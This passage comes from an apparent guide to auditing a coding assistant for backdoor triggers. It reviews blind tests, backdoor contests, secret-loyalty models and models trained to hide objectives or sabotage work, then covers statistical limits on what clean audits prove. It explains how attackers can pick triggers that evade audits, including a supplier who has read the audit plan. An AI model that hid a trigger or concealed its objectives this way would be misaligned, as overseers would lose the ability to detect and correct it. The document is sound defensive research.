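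The auditor should also keep the material from each stage of the search. Some of the models that the Microsoft scanner missed had produced text containing the trigger, but the scanner failed to identify it. Anyone who had kept that text could search it again with a better method.

An audit should list unfinished searches under a separate heading. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their smallest models, some runs did not finish within 24 hours. An auditor who listed those runs as "nothing found" would wrongly imply that the searches had finished.

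The record should give the auditor's reason for dismissing each candidate and the model answers that support it. If the auditor dismisses ") execute('/" as ordinary code that draws careless answers from any model, the record should show how often it had the same effect on the public base model.

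## Measuring how often the audit misses a planted trigger

Suppose every search of the coding assistant has come back empty. The strength of this evidence depends on the procedure's sensitivity, the share of models with a real trigger that it flags. An empty result is good evidence that the assistant has no trigger if the procedure flags 18 out of 20 such models, but weak evidence if it flags only two, because the other 18 get the same report as a clean model.

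The auditor can't measure the audit's sensitivity on the coding assistant, because nobody knows whether it has a trigger. Somebody has to plant known triggers in other models and count how many the same procedure finds.

### Setting up a blind test

The organisers of the test prepare three types of model, and the auditors examine them without knowing which type each one is. Models with planted triggers show how often the audit misses a trigger. Matched controls show whether the auditors are detecting a backdoor or only unusual training data. Clean models, fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, show how often the audit raises a false alarm. The auditors should not know how many models are of each type, because an auditor who knows that half have triggers may keep looking until half have been flagged.

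Anthropic tested its own pre-deployment audit on five models. Three had learned to sabotage work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but generally only when people inside Anthropic used them. The other two were ordinary models. A human auditor working with an automated one had to predict which models had learned sabotage. Anthropic had not trained those models to hide what they were doing, so the test covers only basic cases.

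The organisers of a test should commit to the answers before anyone starts. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* included seven models: one with an undeclared trigger, five decoys and one teaching example. The organisers published a hash of each file and a cryptographic commitment to the answer, so that entrants could check afterwards that the answer hadn't been changed.

A test of the audit also needs a rule for what counts as a hit. If calling a model backdoored is enough, an auditor who flags every model has perfect sensitivity. A better rule requires the auditor to produce an input that switches on the planted behaviour, or to correctly describe the trigger or the behaviour.

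### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported a blind test in which four teams audited one model. The researchers had first trained the model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models make 52 mistakes, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these mistakes and to keep quiet about it. The model ended up doing whatever would score well according to the documents, including exploiting mistakes that the further training had left out. This behaviour is broader than a backdoor with one trigger, although many of the habits appeared only in a particular setting, such as a recipe or a poem.

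To succeed, a team had to explain the cause and identify more than 90% of the 52 habits.

| Team | Access | What happened | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | An internal feature led to the invented documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Prompting and internal features led to the documents | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no feature analysis | Prompting and keyword searches led to the documents | 10 |
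| 4 | Prompts and answers only | The team did not find the objective | More than 70 |

Access to the training data separated the successful teams from the unsuccessful one. Team 3 had the weights but used the model only by sending prompts and reading answers, as Team 4 did. Team 3 began the model's reply with words about what the model should remember not to mention, then let the model continue. The continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Team 3 was about to search the data for those words when a search for a recurring fictional name turned up one of the documents. These documents made up only one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts the teams received.

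Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the habits. Marks and colleagues are confident the task was possible without the data, because the model described the mistakes in detail when asked about the Oxford study. But Team 4 had far more explanations to consider, and could not rule out, for instance, that the developers had trained each odd habit directly.

Three of the four teams succeeded, but we can't infer a sensitivity of 75% from this, because they all examined the same model, with different access and different numbers of people. They had no clean model to examine, so we also can't tell from their results how often an audit raises a false alarm. If the supplier of the coding assistant refuses to share its training data, the auditor will have the weights but not the data, and none of the four teams worked under that condition.

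### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. Entrants could download the weights or query the models through a service that also returned activations. They could first practise on a model with 7 billion weights.

Jane Street published the results of its dormant LLM challenge in May. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) quotes part of the statement, and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* (tushard) summarises it. The challenge had about 100 entrants.

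| Model | Trigger | Behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting grid for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, drawn with dots and the letter O | Works out the next grid | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

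Together, the entrants fully identified one of the three large backdoors, even though they had the weights and knew that every model had a backdoor. The warm-up was easier partly because its trigger was broader than Jane Street had intended, and often fired when a prompt merely mentioned pi.

The contest also produced several convincing false positives. In March, Kruger published a write-up claiming to have solved all three large models. The evidence was that each model normally refused to say "I hate you" 100 times, but complied when the operator's instructions contained a certain phrase. For Model 1, the phrase was "Current date: October 2025". Kruger had tried other months and years, and none worked.

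After the results came out, Kruger withdrew all three claims. The models had been following the instructions, as heavily instruction-tuned models often do. Trying other dates showed that the exact wording mattered, but not that a backdoor caused the effect. To show that, Kruger would have needed to know how often similar phrases had the same effect on the original DeepSeek-V3. Kruger's analysis of the weights had turned up many dots and letter Os, the characters in the real trigger, but Kruger dismissed them as noise and pursued English words such as "October" instead.

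Kruger's write-up would have scored three out of three under a rule that counted any flagged model as a hit, because all three models had backdoors.

Another team ran better controls and still got Model 1 wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes how the team exaggerated the difference between the warm-up model's weights and those of the public model it came from. The exaggerated model began to write out the golden ratio without any trigger. A gradient search for inputs that produced the golden ratio then found strings containing "pi". On the large models, the same approach suggested that each backdoor made the model repeat a token endlessly, and for Model 1 the token was "ODE". The gradient search found no reliable trigger for these repetitions in the original DeepSeek-V3, which made the team more confident, though zxsimon said the answers for Models 1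 and 2 were less certain than the one for Model 3. An auditor who had measured this procedure's sensitivity only on the warm-up model would have badly overestimated its sensitivity on the large ones.

In the Jane Street contest, tushard asked Model 1 for a login function using the best security practices. The model normally compared hashed passwords, but after the instruction "Current year: 2025." it compared them as plain text. The year 2026 did not have this effect, but "Hello." did, so the behaviour was less specific than a textbook backdoor. Jane Street had not planted it, so it counted as a false positive. An auditor who found it in the coding assistant would still need to test the instruction on many tasks and on the public model, because a company would want to know about a phrase that reliably weakens its code, whatever the cause.

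The contest included no clean models, so it can't provide a false-positive rate. Entrants also had a reason to submit a candidate for every model, even a weak one, whereas an auditor may report finding nothing.

### Looking for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tried five questioning techniques on their loyal models: asking directly, writing the start of the model's answer, writing the start of its private notes, having it continue raw text, and letting it write the user's messages as well as its own. For each technique and model, they ran ten prompts three times each, for a total of 30 attempts. The table shows how the results depended on what the auditor already knew.

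| What the auditor knew | Detection rate, by technique and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to somebody | 0% |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician who benefits, but not the condition | 0–17% |

Across the seven loyal models, the three rows of zeros represent 3,150 attempts with no confirmed detections. Thirty attempts would be weak evidence, because a technique that works one time in ten still fails 30 times in a row about 4% of the time.

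The last row looks better if we count models instead of attempts. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, asking directly worked in one to five of the 30 attempts on six of the seven models, and never on the seventh. A real auditor needs only one success to start investigating. By this count, direct questioning flagged six of the seven loyal models and none of the three untrained ones, on which no technique produced a confirmed detection.

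That count overstates the method's sensitivity. All seven models had the same loyalty, so the result is closer to one planted trigger in seven versions than to seven independent tests. Lamerton and Roger also checked the flagged answers by hand, knowing what they were looking for. An auditor who didn't know the politician's name would have to repeat the questions for every plausible politician, with more chances of a false alarm each time. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of politician and condition, but they estimate that even a moderately long list would cost too much to search in full.

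### Automated auditors

Since mid-2025, researchers have increasingly used AI models as auditors. These models can repeat the same audit many times, which human teams cannot do once they have learned the answer.

Petri, the automated auditor that Lamerton and Roger used, holds long conversations with a model and scores the results. It could not reliably tell the loyal models from untrained ones until it was given both the politician and the condition, and even then its automatic scores did not consistently separate them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an Anthropic agent did better on other planted behaviours, holding hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovering seven out of ten.

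*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. It has 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in a model with 70 billion weights, using four training recipes. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others need a trigger in the broad sense. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when discussing foreign policy.

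The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, with a fixed budget and a choice of extra tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best tool, which generated varied text openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

Adding a tool sometimes made the audit worse. With summaries of Petri's conversations, the success rate fell to 30.9%. The auditor identified a model that gave in to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17. But it identified a model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37, down from 60, because it spent its time following up Petri's findings. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence that the auditor misread or ignored. An auditor therefore can't work out a procedure's sensitivity by adding up the rates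 of its parts, and has to test the whole procedure as it will run in the real audit.

The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. In ordinary conversation, the auditor rarely detected one model's favouritism towards Anthropic staff. A tool that made the model write the user's messages revealed this favouritism in 15 of 16 audits for one training recipe and 14 of 16 for another, because the invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

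These rates are not directly comparable with a detector's sensitivity, because every model in the collection had a planted behaviour. The auditor also had to make ten guesses about each model, and would have done the same for a clean one.

### TrojAI's hidden test models

The US research programme TrojAI (final report by Reese and colleagues) ran blind tests of automatic detectors starting in 2020. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, and the organisers ran it on models the team had never seen.

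Backdoored models were included in one of the language-model rounds only if their triggers fired more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors separated these models from clean ones perfectly. The organisers then tried the same detectors on 12 models they had left out because their triggers fired less often. Results varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, most detectors lost very little accuracy on weaker triggers, so an auditor can't assume that the loss will be large or small. Auditors therefore have to report the range of firing rates on which the sensitivity was measured.

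Many detectors also overfitted to the models in a particular round. They worked well across different model designs and data sources but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. They sometimes flagged clean models because of accidental weaknesses, known as natural trojans. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

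Reese and colleagues conclude that reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. Reading the weights was faster but became much less effective on large models. Reese and colleagues also call today's largest language models an unsolved security problem. The programme did not evaluate models with more than about 7 billion weights, which is the size of the coding assistant.

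### Do planted triggers resemble real ones?

All these measurements depend on triggers that researchers made for the purpose, and a real one might be easier or harder to find.

Planted triggers are probably too easy to find. Researchers want a backdoor that works, so they train it heavily. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest to find backdoors in five models. The organisers poisoned 25% of the training data to ensure the backdoors were strong. Marks and colleagues point out that their invented documents stated the model's secret outright, which may have made their auditing game unrealistically easy for teams with access to the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a real problem might develop from many scattered influences.

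Behaviours planted for a test can also be harder to find than real ones. Marks and colleagues trained their model to conceal its objective. A trigger that arose by accident would not have had this training, and a careless attacker might not bother with it.

The way researchers plant a behaviour can greatly affect how often audits find it. In *AuditBench*, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. The average was 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. Both groups covered the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which training method best represents future models, and recommend testing on many. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* similarly describes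 evaluations such as Petri as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

I find the objection decisive against any single figure for sensitivity, but not against planting triggers.

A procedure that misses strong triggers nobody tried to hide will probably miss subtler ones too. Finding these easy plants doesn't show that it can find subtler ones, so the organisers also need hard plants. With both, the auditor can report a range of miss rates. A separate team that knows the audit procedure can also plant triggers designed to defeat it. The results still apply only to triggers like the planted ones, because nobody has a representative sample of what real attackers do.

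### Choosing the plants for the coding assistant

The organisers of a test for the coding assistant could proceed as follows.

1. **Use the same starting point.** They fine-tune copies of the public model on ordinary coding data, as the supplier did, and mix the poisoned examples into it.
2. **Draw triggers from every declared class.** They choose single tokens and pairs at random, and write the combinations of date, topic and organisation without seeing the auditor's 5,000 cases.
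3. **Vary the difficulty.** Within each class, they vary the firing rate, the share of poisoned examples and the method of planting, including direct edits to the weights.
4. **Check what they have made.** They measure each trigger's firing rate and test near variants, since a trigger may turn out broader than they intended, as Jane Street's did.
5. **Add controls.** They train a matched control for each planted-trigger model, along with a group of clean models.
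6. **Seal the answers and freeze the procedure.** The auditor uses the same searches, time limits and thresholds as in the real audit, and does not adjust them after seeing the results.

Near variants matter especially for Class B. A million random pairs will almost certainly miss an exact trigger in that class, but will probably catch one with many working substitutes. A sensitivity for Class B therefore means little unless the auditor also states how close to the trigger a guess had to be to work.

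Suppose the test uses 20 planted triggers per class, the pairs in Class B work only in their exact form, and the results are these:

| Models | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, single tokens | 20 | 19 |
| Class B, exact pairs | 20 | 0 |
| Class C, dates, topics and organisations | 20 | 6 |
| Matched controls | 60 | 3 |
| Clean models | 20 | 1 |

The overall sensitivity is 25 out of 60, or 42%, but this figure depends on the mix of triggers the organisers planted. With 40 single tokens and ten triggers from each of the other classes, the same procedure would have scored about 68%. The auditor should therefore report each class separately, with the counts. For Class C, the audit found 6 of 20 triggers, or 30%, but the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

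Running the declared tests on all 140 models would take about 162 million queries, or 45 hours at 1,000 queries a second, not counting any checks of the code. If that is too much, the organisers can use fewer models and accept wider ranges, or drop a class and say so.

The auditor could write: "This procedure flagged 19 of 20 models with single-token triggers, none of 20 with exact two-token triggers, and 6 of 20 with triggers that combined a date, a topic and an organisation. It also flagged 4 of 80 models without triggers. We did not measure its sensitivity to triggers based on longer phrases, input length or earlier turns of a conversation." The report should also give the range of firing rates and the planting methods, so that readers can tell whether a trigger that worries them resembles any the auditor tested.

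## Calculating what a null result supports

Suppose the audit of the coding assistant has found nothing, and the blind test has shown how often the same procedure misses a planted trigger. The auditor can then calculate an upper limit on how often the unwanted behaviour appears in a described set of runs, and how much the clean result should lower the company's estimated probability that the assistant has a trigger.

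### Zero events in n runs

Suppose every run has the same chance p of showing the behaviour, and no run affects another. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a completely clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 runs or more this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

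| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The 520-run row matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers to all 520 prompts 59% of the time. At a true rate of 1%, that would happen only 0.5% of the time. Finding no harmful answers is therefore good evidence against a common behaviour but poor evidence against a rare one.

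The 95% means that a model with a rate above the limit would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, the auditor needs an estimate from before the test, which Bayes' rule, covered below, combines with the test result.

### Counting independent runs

The formula gives too low a limit if the runs resemble one another. If the three answers to each of Lamerton and Roger's ten prompts always agreed, the auditor would effectively have ten results instead of 30, and the upper limit would be 26% instead of 9.5%.

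Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within a group. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so each run carries less than a third of the information of an independent run. If the assistant's 5,000 written cases came from templates like that, the limit of 0.06% would rise to about 0.2%. This is only an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation statistically where it matters.

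Kaur counts an adaptive search as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one after reading the previous answer. To run a second trial, the expert must start the search again without using anything learned in the first. So an auditor can't use the thousands of prompts from a gradient search or an automated conversation as n in the formula.

### Why the limit does not constrain an attacker

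The limit applies only to the population the auditor drew the runs from, and an attacker can choose a trigger that almost never appears in that population.

Lamerton and Roger's loyal models show how far a bound from clean tests can fall below the rate under the activating condition. Thirty clean answers to direct questions put the rate of loyal behaviour below 9.5% for questions of that kind, and 20 clean automated audits put it below 13.9% for audits of that kind. The same models showed the behaviour in about 70% of the conversations that met the activating condition, which neither bound covers.

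More runs from the same population do not help. Kaur makes the general point that a harm could be confined to inputs that make up a tiny share of the test but nearly all of what the model receives in use. Without an assumption that connects the two populations, a clean test puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use. That assumption is doubtful even for ordinary users, and it is usually false for an attacker who wants to avoid the test.

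### Class A: every single token, three times

In Class A the auditor ran every candidate, so an attacker who uses a single token cannot pick an untested one. The tests can still miss the trigger if it does not fire. If it fires with probability r on each run, three runs will all miss it with probability (1 − r)³.

| Firing rate | Chance of escaping three runs | Runs per token to catch it 95% of the time | Time for all 50,000 tokens at 1,000 queries a second |
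|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.01% | 1 | 50 seconds |
| 70% | 2.7% | 3 | 2.5 minutes |
| 20% | 51% | 14 | 12 minutes |
| 5% | 86% | 59 | 49 minutes |

The number of tokens does not weaken these figures. The sweep finds nothing only if it misses every working token, so a second working token would make a null result less likely. Three runs are enough to detect a trigger that fires 70% of the time, but they would detect one that fires 20% of the time no more than half the time. Raising the number of runs to 14 would add less than ten minutes of queries.

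The chance of detecting a trigger also depends on which tasks the auditor uses for the three runs. Suppose a trigger always works on 70% of coding tasks and never on the rest. If all three runs use the same task, they all succeed or all fail, and the auditor misses the trigger 30% of the time. With one run on each of three tasks chosen at random, the auditor misses it 2.7% of the time.

The table's figures also hold only if the auditor notices every flaw. If the checks catch only 70% of the flaws, a trigger that fires 70% of the time produces a visible flaw in 49% of runs and goes undetected 13% of the time.

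### Class B: a million random pairs

The million pairs in Class B are 0.04% of the 2.5 billion possible pairs. If exactly one pair works, the sample misses it with probability 99.96%, so the clean result would have been almost as likely with this trigger in the model as without it.

Under the zero-event limit, fewer than three random pairs in a million switch on the behaviour. With 2.5 billion possible pairs, that still allows about 7,500 working pairs, and an attacker needs only one. If working pairs fired only 70% of the time, the limit would allow about 10,700.

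The table shows how near variants change the result, assuming that every working pair always fires.

| Working pairs | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample misses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 99.96% |
| 2,500 (50 substitutes for each token) | 1 | 37% |
| 7,500 | 3 | 5% |
| 10,000 (100 substitutes for each token) | 4 | 2% |

The auditor can therefore say that the assistant probably has no two-token trigger as loose as the one in the last row. To have a 95% chance of testing a trigger that consists of one exact pair, the auditor would have to test 95% of all pairs, which would take about 27 days at 1,000 queries a second.

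### Class C: 5,000 written cases

Finding zero flaws in 5,000 cases gives an upper limit of 0.06% on the flaw rate. But because the auditor wrote the cases by hand, the limit applies at best to cases that this auditor would think of.

The auditor could make the figure meaningful by listing 40 dates, 50 topics and 60 organisations, and drawing 5,000 of the 120,000 combinations at random. The limit would then allow about 70 working combinations. Whether the sample would catch a particular trigger depends on how many of its parts have to match:

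- If the trigger is one organisation, with any date and topic, 2,000 combinations work and the sample is practically certain to include one.
- If it is one organisation together with one topic, 40 combinations work and the sample misses them all 18% of the time.
- If the date must match as well, only one combination works and the sample misses it 96% of the time.

In every case, the audit would miss a trigger based on an organisation that is not on the list of 60. The company can help by naming the customers, projects and dates that an attacker would most want to target.

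### Bayes' rule for a clean result

None of these limits gives the probability that the assistant has a trigger. Bayes' rule does, if the auditor can supply three numbers: the prior π, which is the probability of a trigger before the audit, the sensitivity s, and the share f of trigger-free models that the procedure flags by mistake. After a clean result,

P(trigger) = π(1 − s) ÷ [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

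If 100 of 10,000 assistants (1%) have a trigger, a procedure with 88% sensitivity and no false positives flags 88 of them. The other 12 pass, along with the 9,900 that have no trigger, so the probability that a passing assistant has a trigger is 12 in 9,912, or 0.12%. With 10% sensitivity, 90 assistants with triggers pass, and the probability falls only from 1% to 0.90%.

The Microsoft scanner detected 36 out of 41, a sensitivity of 88%, but an auditor could use that figure only for triggers very similar to the one phrase in that test. A trigger based on meaning might be much closer to the 10% case.

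| Probability before the audit | After a clean result, sensitivity 88% | After a clean result, sensitivity 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.90% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 9.1% |

The prior matters as much as the audit, and nobody has good data for the prior. So few cases have been documented outside the laboratory that an auditor who reports "a 0.12% chance of a trigger" is mostly reporting a guess. Reporting how much the result changes the odds is more useful. With no false positives, a clean result multiplies the odds of a trigger by 1 − s, which is 0.12 in one column and 0.90 in the other. The company can then apply that factor to its own estimate of the prior odds.

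False positives hardly affect the meaning of a clean result, but they matter far more when the procedure raises a flag. If the procedure wrongly flagged 5% of trigger-free assistants, the 0.12% would become 0.13%, but only about 15% of the flagged assistants would have a trigger. A procedure that flags nearly everything is also useless for clearing models. Kaur points out that if it flags safe and unsafe models equally often, a clean result is no evidence either way.

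Kaur also gives a rule for deciding how much evidence is enough, based on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the company thinks that adopting an assistant with a trigger would be 1,000 times as bad as wrongly turning down a good one. It should then adopt the assistant only if the odds of a trigger are below 1 in 1,000. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, a clean result must multiply the odds by 0.099 or less, which requires a sensitivity of at least 90%, so a procedure with 88% falls just short. If adopting an assistant with a trigger were only 100 times as bad, the company would need almost no evidence from the audit, because its starting odds are already close to 1 in 100.

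### How the answer depends on the mix of triggers

In the invented test results for the coding assistant, the procedure caught 95% of single-token triggers, none of the exact pairs, and 30% of the combinations of date, topic and organisation. The next table uses a prior of 1% and a false positive rate of zero throughout, and varies only the mix of these three trigger types.

| If the assistant has a trigger, it is | Overall sensitivity | Probability after a clean result |
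|---|---|---|
| 80% likely to be in Class A, 10% in B, 10% in C | 79% | 0.21% |
| Equally likely to be in each class | 42% | 0.59% |
| 10% likely to be in Class A, 10% in B, 80% in C | 34% | 0.67% |
| 10% likely to be in each class, 70% outside all three | 12.5% | 0.88% |

The last row assumes that the procedure catches nothing outside the declared classes. The audit is the same in every row, but the remaining probability is four times as high in the last row as in the first.

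A clean result also changes which triggers are most likely. If the three classes were equally likely before the audit, any trigger that remains after a clean result has a 57% chance of being an exact pair, 40% of being in Class C and 3% of being a single token. A company should spend any further testing budget on Class C or longer phrases, because another sweep of single tokens could remove very little of the remaining risk.

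The mix depends on who might have planted the trigger. A stranger who leaves poisoned text on public websites doesn't know who will audit the model or how. A supplier who has read the audit plan can choose a trigger that the plan doesn't cover. Suppose each accounts for half of the 1% prior, and the procedure catches 80% of the stranger's triggers and none of the supplier's. A clean result lowers the probability of a trigger to 0.6%, and the supplier accounts for five-sixths of that. If the company suspects only a well-informed supplier, a clean result leaves its estimate at 1%.

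Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues proved a general version of this in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024). If there is no limit on the possible training examples, then for any detector designed without assumptions about the attacker, some combination of clean data and backdoor makes it no better than guessing. In a small worked example, an attacker who knew the one statistic that a detector checked altered half the training data without changing that statistic, and the detector flagged nothing unusual. The theorem allows for detectors that work against particular kinds of attack, but a sensitivity figure always depends on an assumption about the attacker, which the auditor has to state.

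### What software engineers learned from failure-free testing

Before language models, engineers faced a similar problem in deciding whether aircraft and power stations could rely on software that had never failed in testing. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) combines clean test results with a prior estimate and information about which inputs the software will receive. Its formulas let an engineer revise the failure estimate if the software is later used on a different mix of inputs. An auditor can do the same if the company starts using the assistant for new kinds of task, but only if the tests included those tasks.

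In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would be expected to run for more than a million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also considered predicting a program's reliability from how much it improved as engineers found and fixed bugs. For one program, finding the last bug that needed fixing would by itself take about 340,000 years.

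Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a simple rule for an observer with no prior knowledge. If a program has run without failure for a time t₀, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50% chance of a failure within the next 1,000. A 50% chance of a billion clean hours therefore requires either observing a billion clean hours first or starting with very strong evidence of another kind. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests for 1,000 hours can expect a million only if they more or less believed in the million before starting. For the coding assistant, that prior evidence would have to come from its provenance.

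Several of their other arguments also apply to triggers. An engineer can test a beam with a heavy load and infer that it will hold a lighter one, but software doesn't allow this kind of inference because it fails on particular combinations of events. Similarly, a clean result for "Quartz tally:" does not show that "Quartz ledger:" is safe. Fixing a fault can also introduce a new one. If the supplier removes a trigger by training the assistant further, the weights change, so the auditor cannot simply add the earlier clean runs to the new ones.

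Littlewood and Strigini also warn against assuming that separate safeguards fail independently. Programs written by different teams for the same task tended to fail together on the difficult inputs. Two trigger searches that each miss 40% of triggers would together miss 16% if their misses were independent, but could miss nearly 40% if both tend to miss the same subtle triggers.

Testing is now far faster than it was in 1993. At 1,000 queries a second, a billion runs take about 12 days. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once very long tests become feasible, other doubts matter more, such as whether the program that judges the results is reliable. A billion clean runs prove little about the coding assistant if the checks cannot detect the flaw an attacker chose.

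The older work also does not account for backdoors. It dealt with unintended faults, set off by inputs that nobody had chosen in order to cause a failure. If the tests resembled real use, a fault too rare to appear in them would also be rare in use. This inference fails for a backdoor, because its owner can choose when to trigger it, even if it never fired in a billion tests.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

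*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate rates too low for ordinary sampling to measure, using small models and a precisely defined population of inputs. One method searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for the search. The other extrapolates from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. Both outperformed plain sampling, and the search-based method did better than extrapolation.

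In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study larger models and behaviour such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour. A prompt that has produced only refusals may still have a small, measurable chance of producing something else. They then extrapolate the trend in the ten highest probabilities in the test to a larger number of prompts.

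The method assumes that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, where p is the elicitation probability of the most dangerous prompt expected among them. Suppose p is 0.03% for 100 prompts and 1.8% for 1,000. Then −ln p has halved, from about 8 to 4. The forecast is that it will halve again to 2 for 10,000 prompts, which gives a p of 14%, and to 1 for 100,000 prompts, which gives 37%.

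When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assumed that the test prompts and later prompts came from the same population, but they point out that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

The extrapolation fails for an exact trigger even without an adaptive attacker. The trend exists because some ordinary prompts come closer than others to producing the behaviour. A well-made backdoor raises the probability of the behaviour to nearly 100% when the trigger appears but doesn't change it for ordinary prompts. The ten highest values, and therefore the forecast, would be about the same with or without the backdoor.

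If a trigger is looser, the behaviour might become more frequent as inputs get closer to it, which would help an auditor find it. Lamerton and Roger's three main models appeared to show the loyal behaviour in 1.5% to 2.5% of conversations that favoured the right politician but lacked the activating condition. This could be a weak sign of the 70% rate, or it could be labelling error, because an AI judge labelled the conversations and all five mistakes found in a check of 50 were false alarms. In either case, an auditor would have to know the politician's name to write such conversations.

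*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents *RareTrap*, a method that estimates the frequency of a rare behaviour in stages. To estimate how often a model gives extremely long answers, it might start with random prompts and keep the 10% that produce the longest answers. It then generates variations of those prompts whose answers are at least as long, keeps the top 10% again, and repeats the process. If half the answers pass the target length after three such rounds, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05%. Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates with as few as 200 queries. They caution that the figures apply to their artificial population of prompts and do not measure how often users would see the behaviour.

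Length is a graded score, so every round has a best 10% to build on. For an exact two-token trigger, the million pairs in Class B all score zero, so the method has no higher-scoring pairs to build on. It could make progress only if part of the trigger raised the score, and ordinary searches also have the best chance of finding triggers of that kind.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives harmful answers to one prompt at a time. It samples from an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the change. With 500 samples it can estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, plain sampling would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. An auditor could use this method to measure how rarely a suspected trigger produces the behaviour, but it does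 not help to find the trigger, because the prompt stays fixed.

Extrapolating from activations has a related weakness. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tests a method that splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts to imitate rare cases. The tests cover probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimate can be biased if the two parts depend on each other, and a trigger could create that dependence in precisely the inputs missing from the sample.

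The most realistic tests use actual conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next answer. They set out in advance to detect any new kind of misaligned behaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. Finding no such behaviour in 100,000 conversations would give about the same upper limit on its rate. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates were closely correlated, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system, such as how software tools behaved.

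The company could replay its own past coding requests through the assistant in the same way, which would test it on real tasks instead of the auditor's invented ones. A clean result would put an upper limit on how often employees are likely to set off the behaviour by accident. It would not rule out triggers missing from those requests, such as a phrase an attacker has not yet typed or a future date.

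## When absence can be proved and when it cannot

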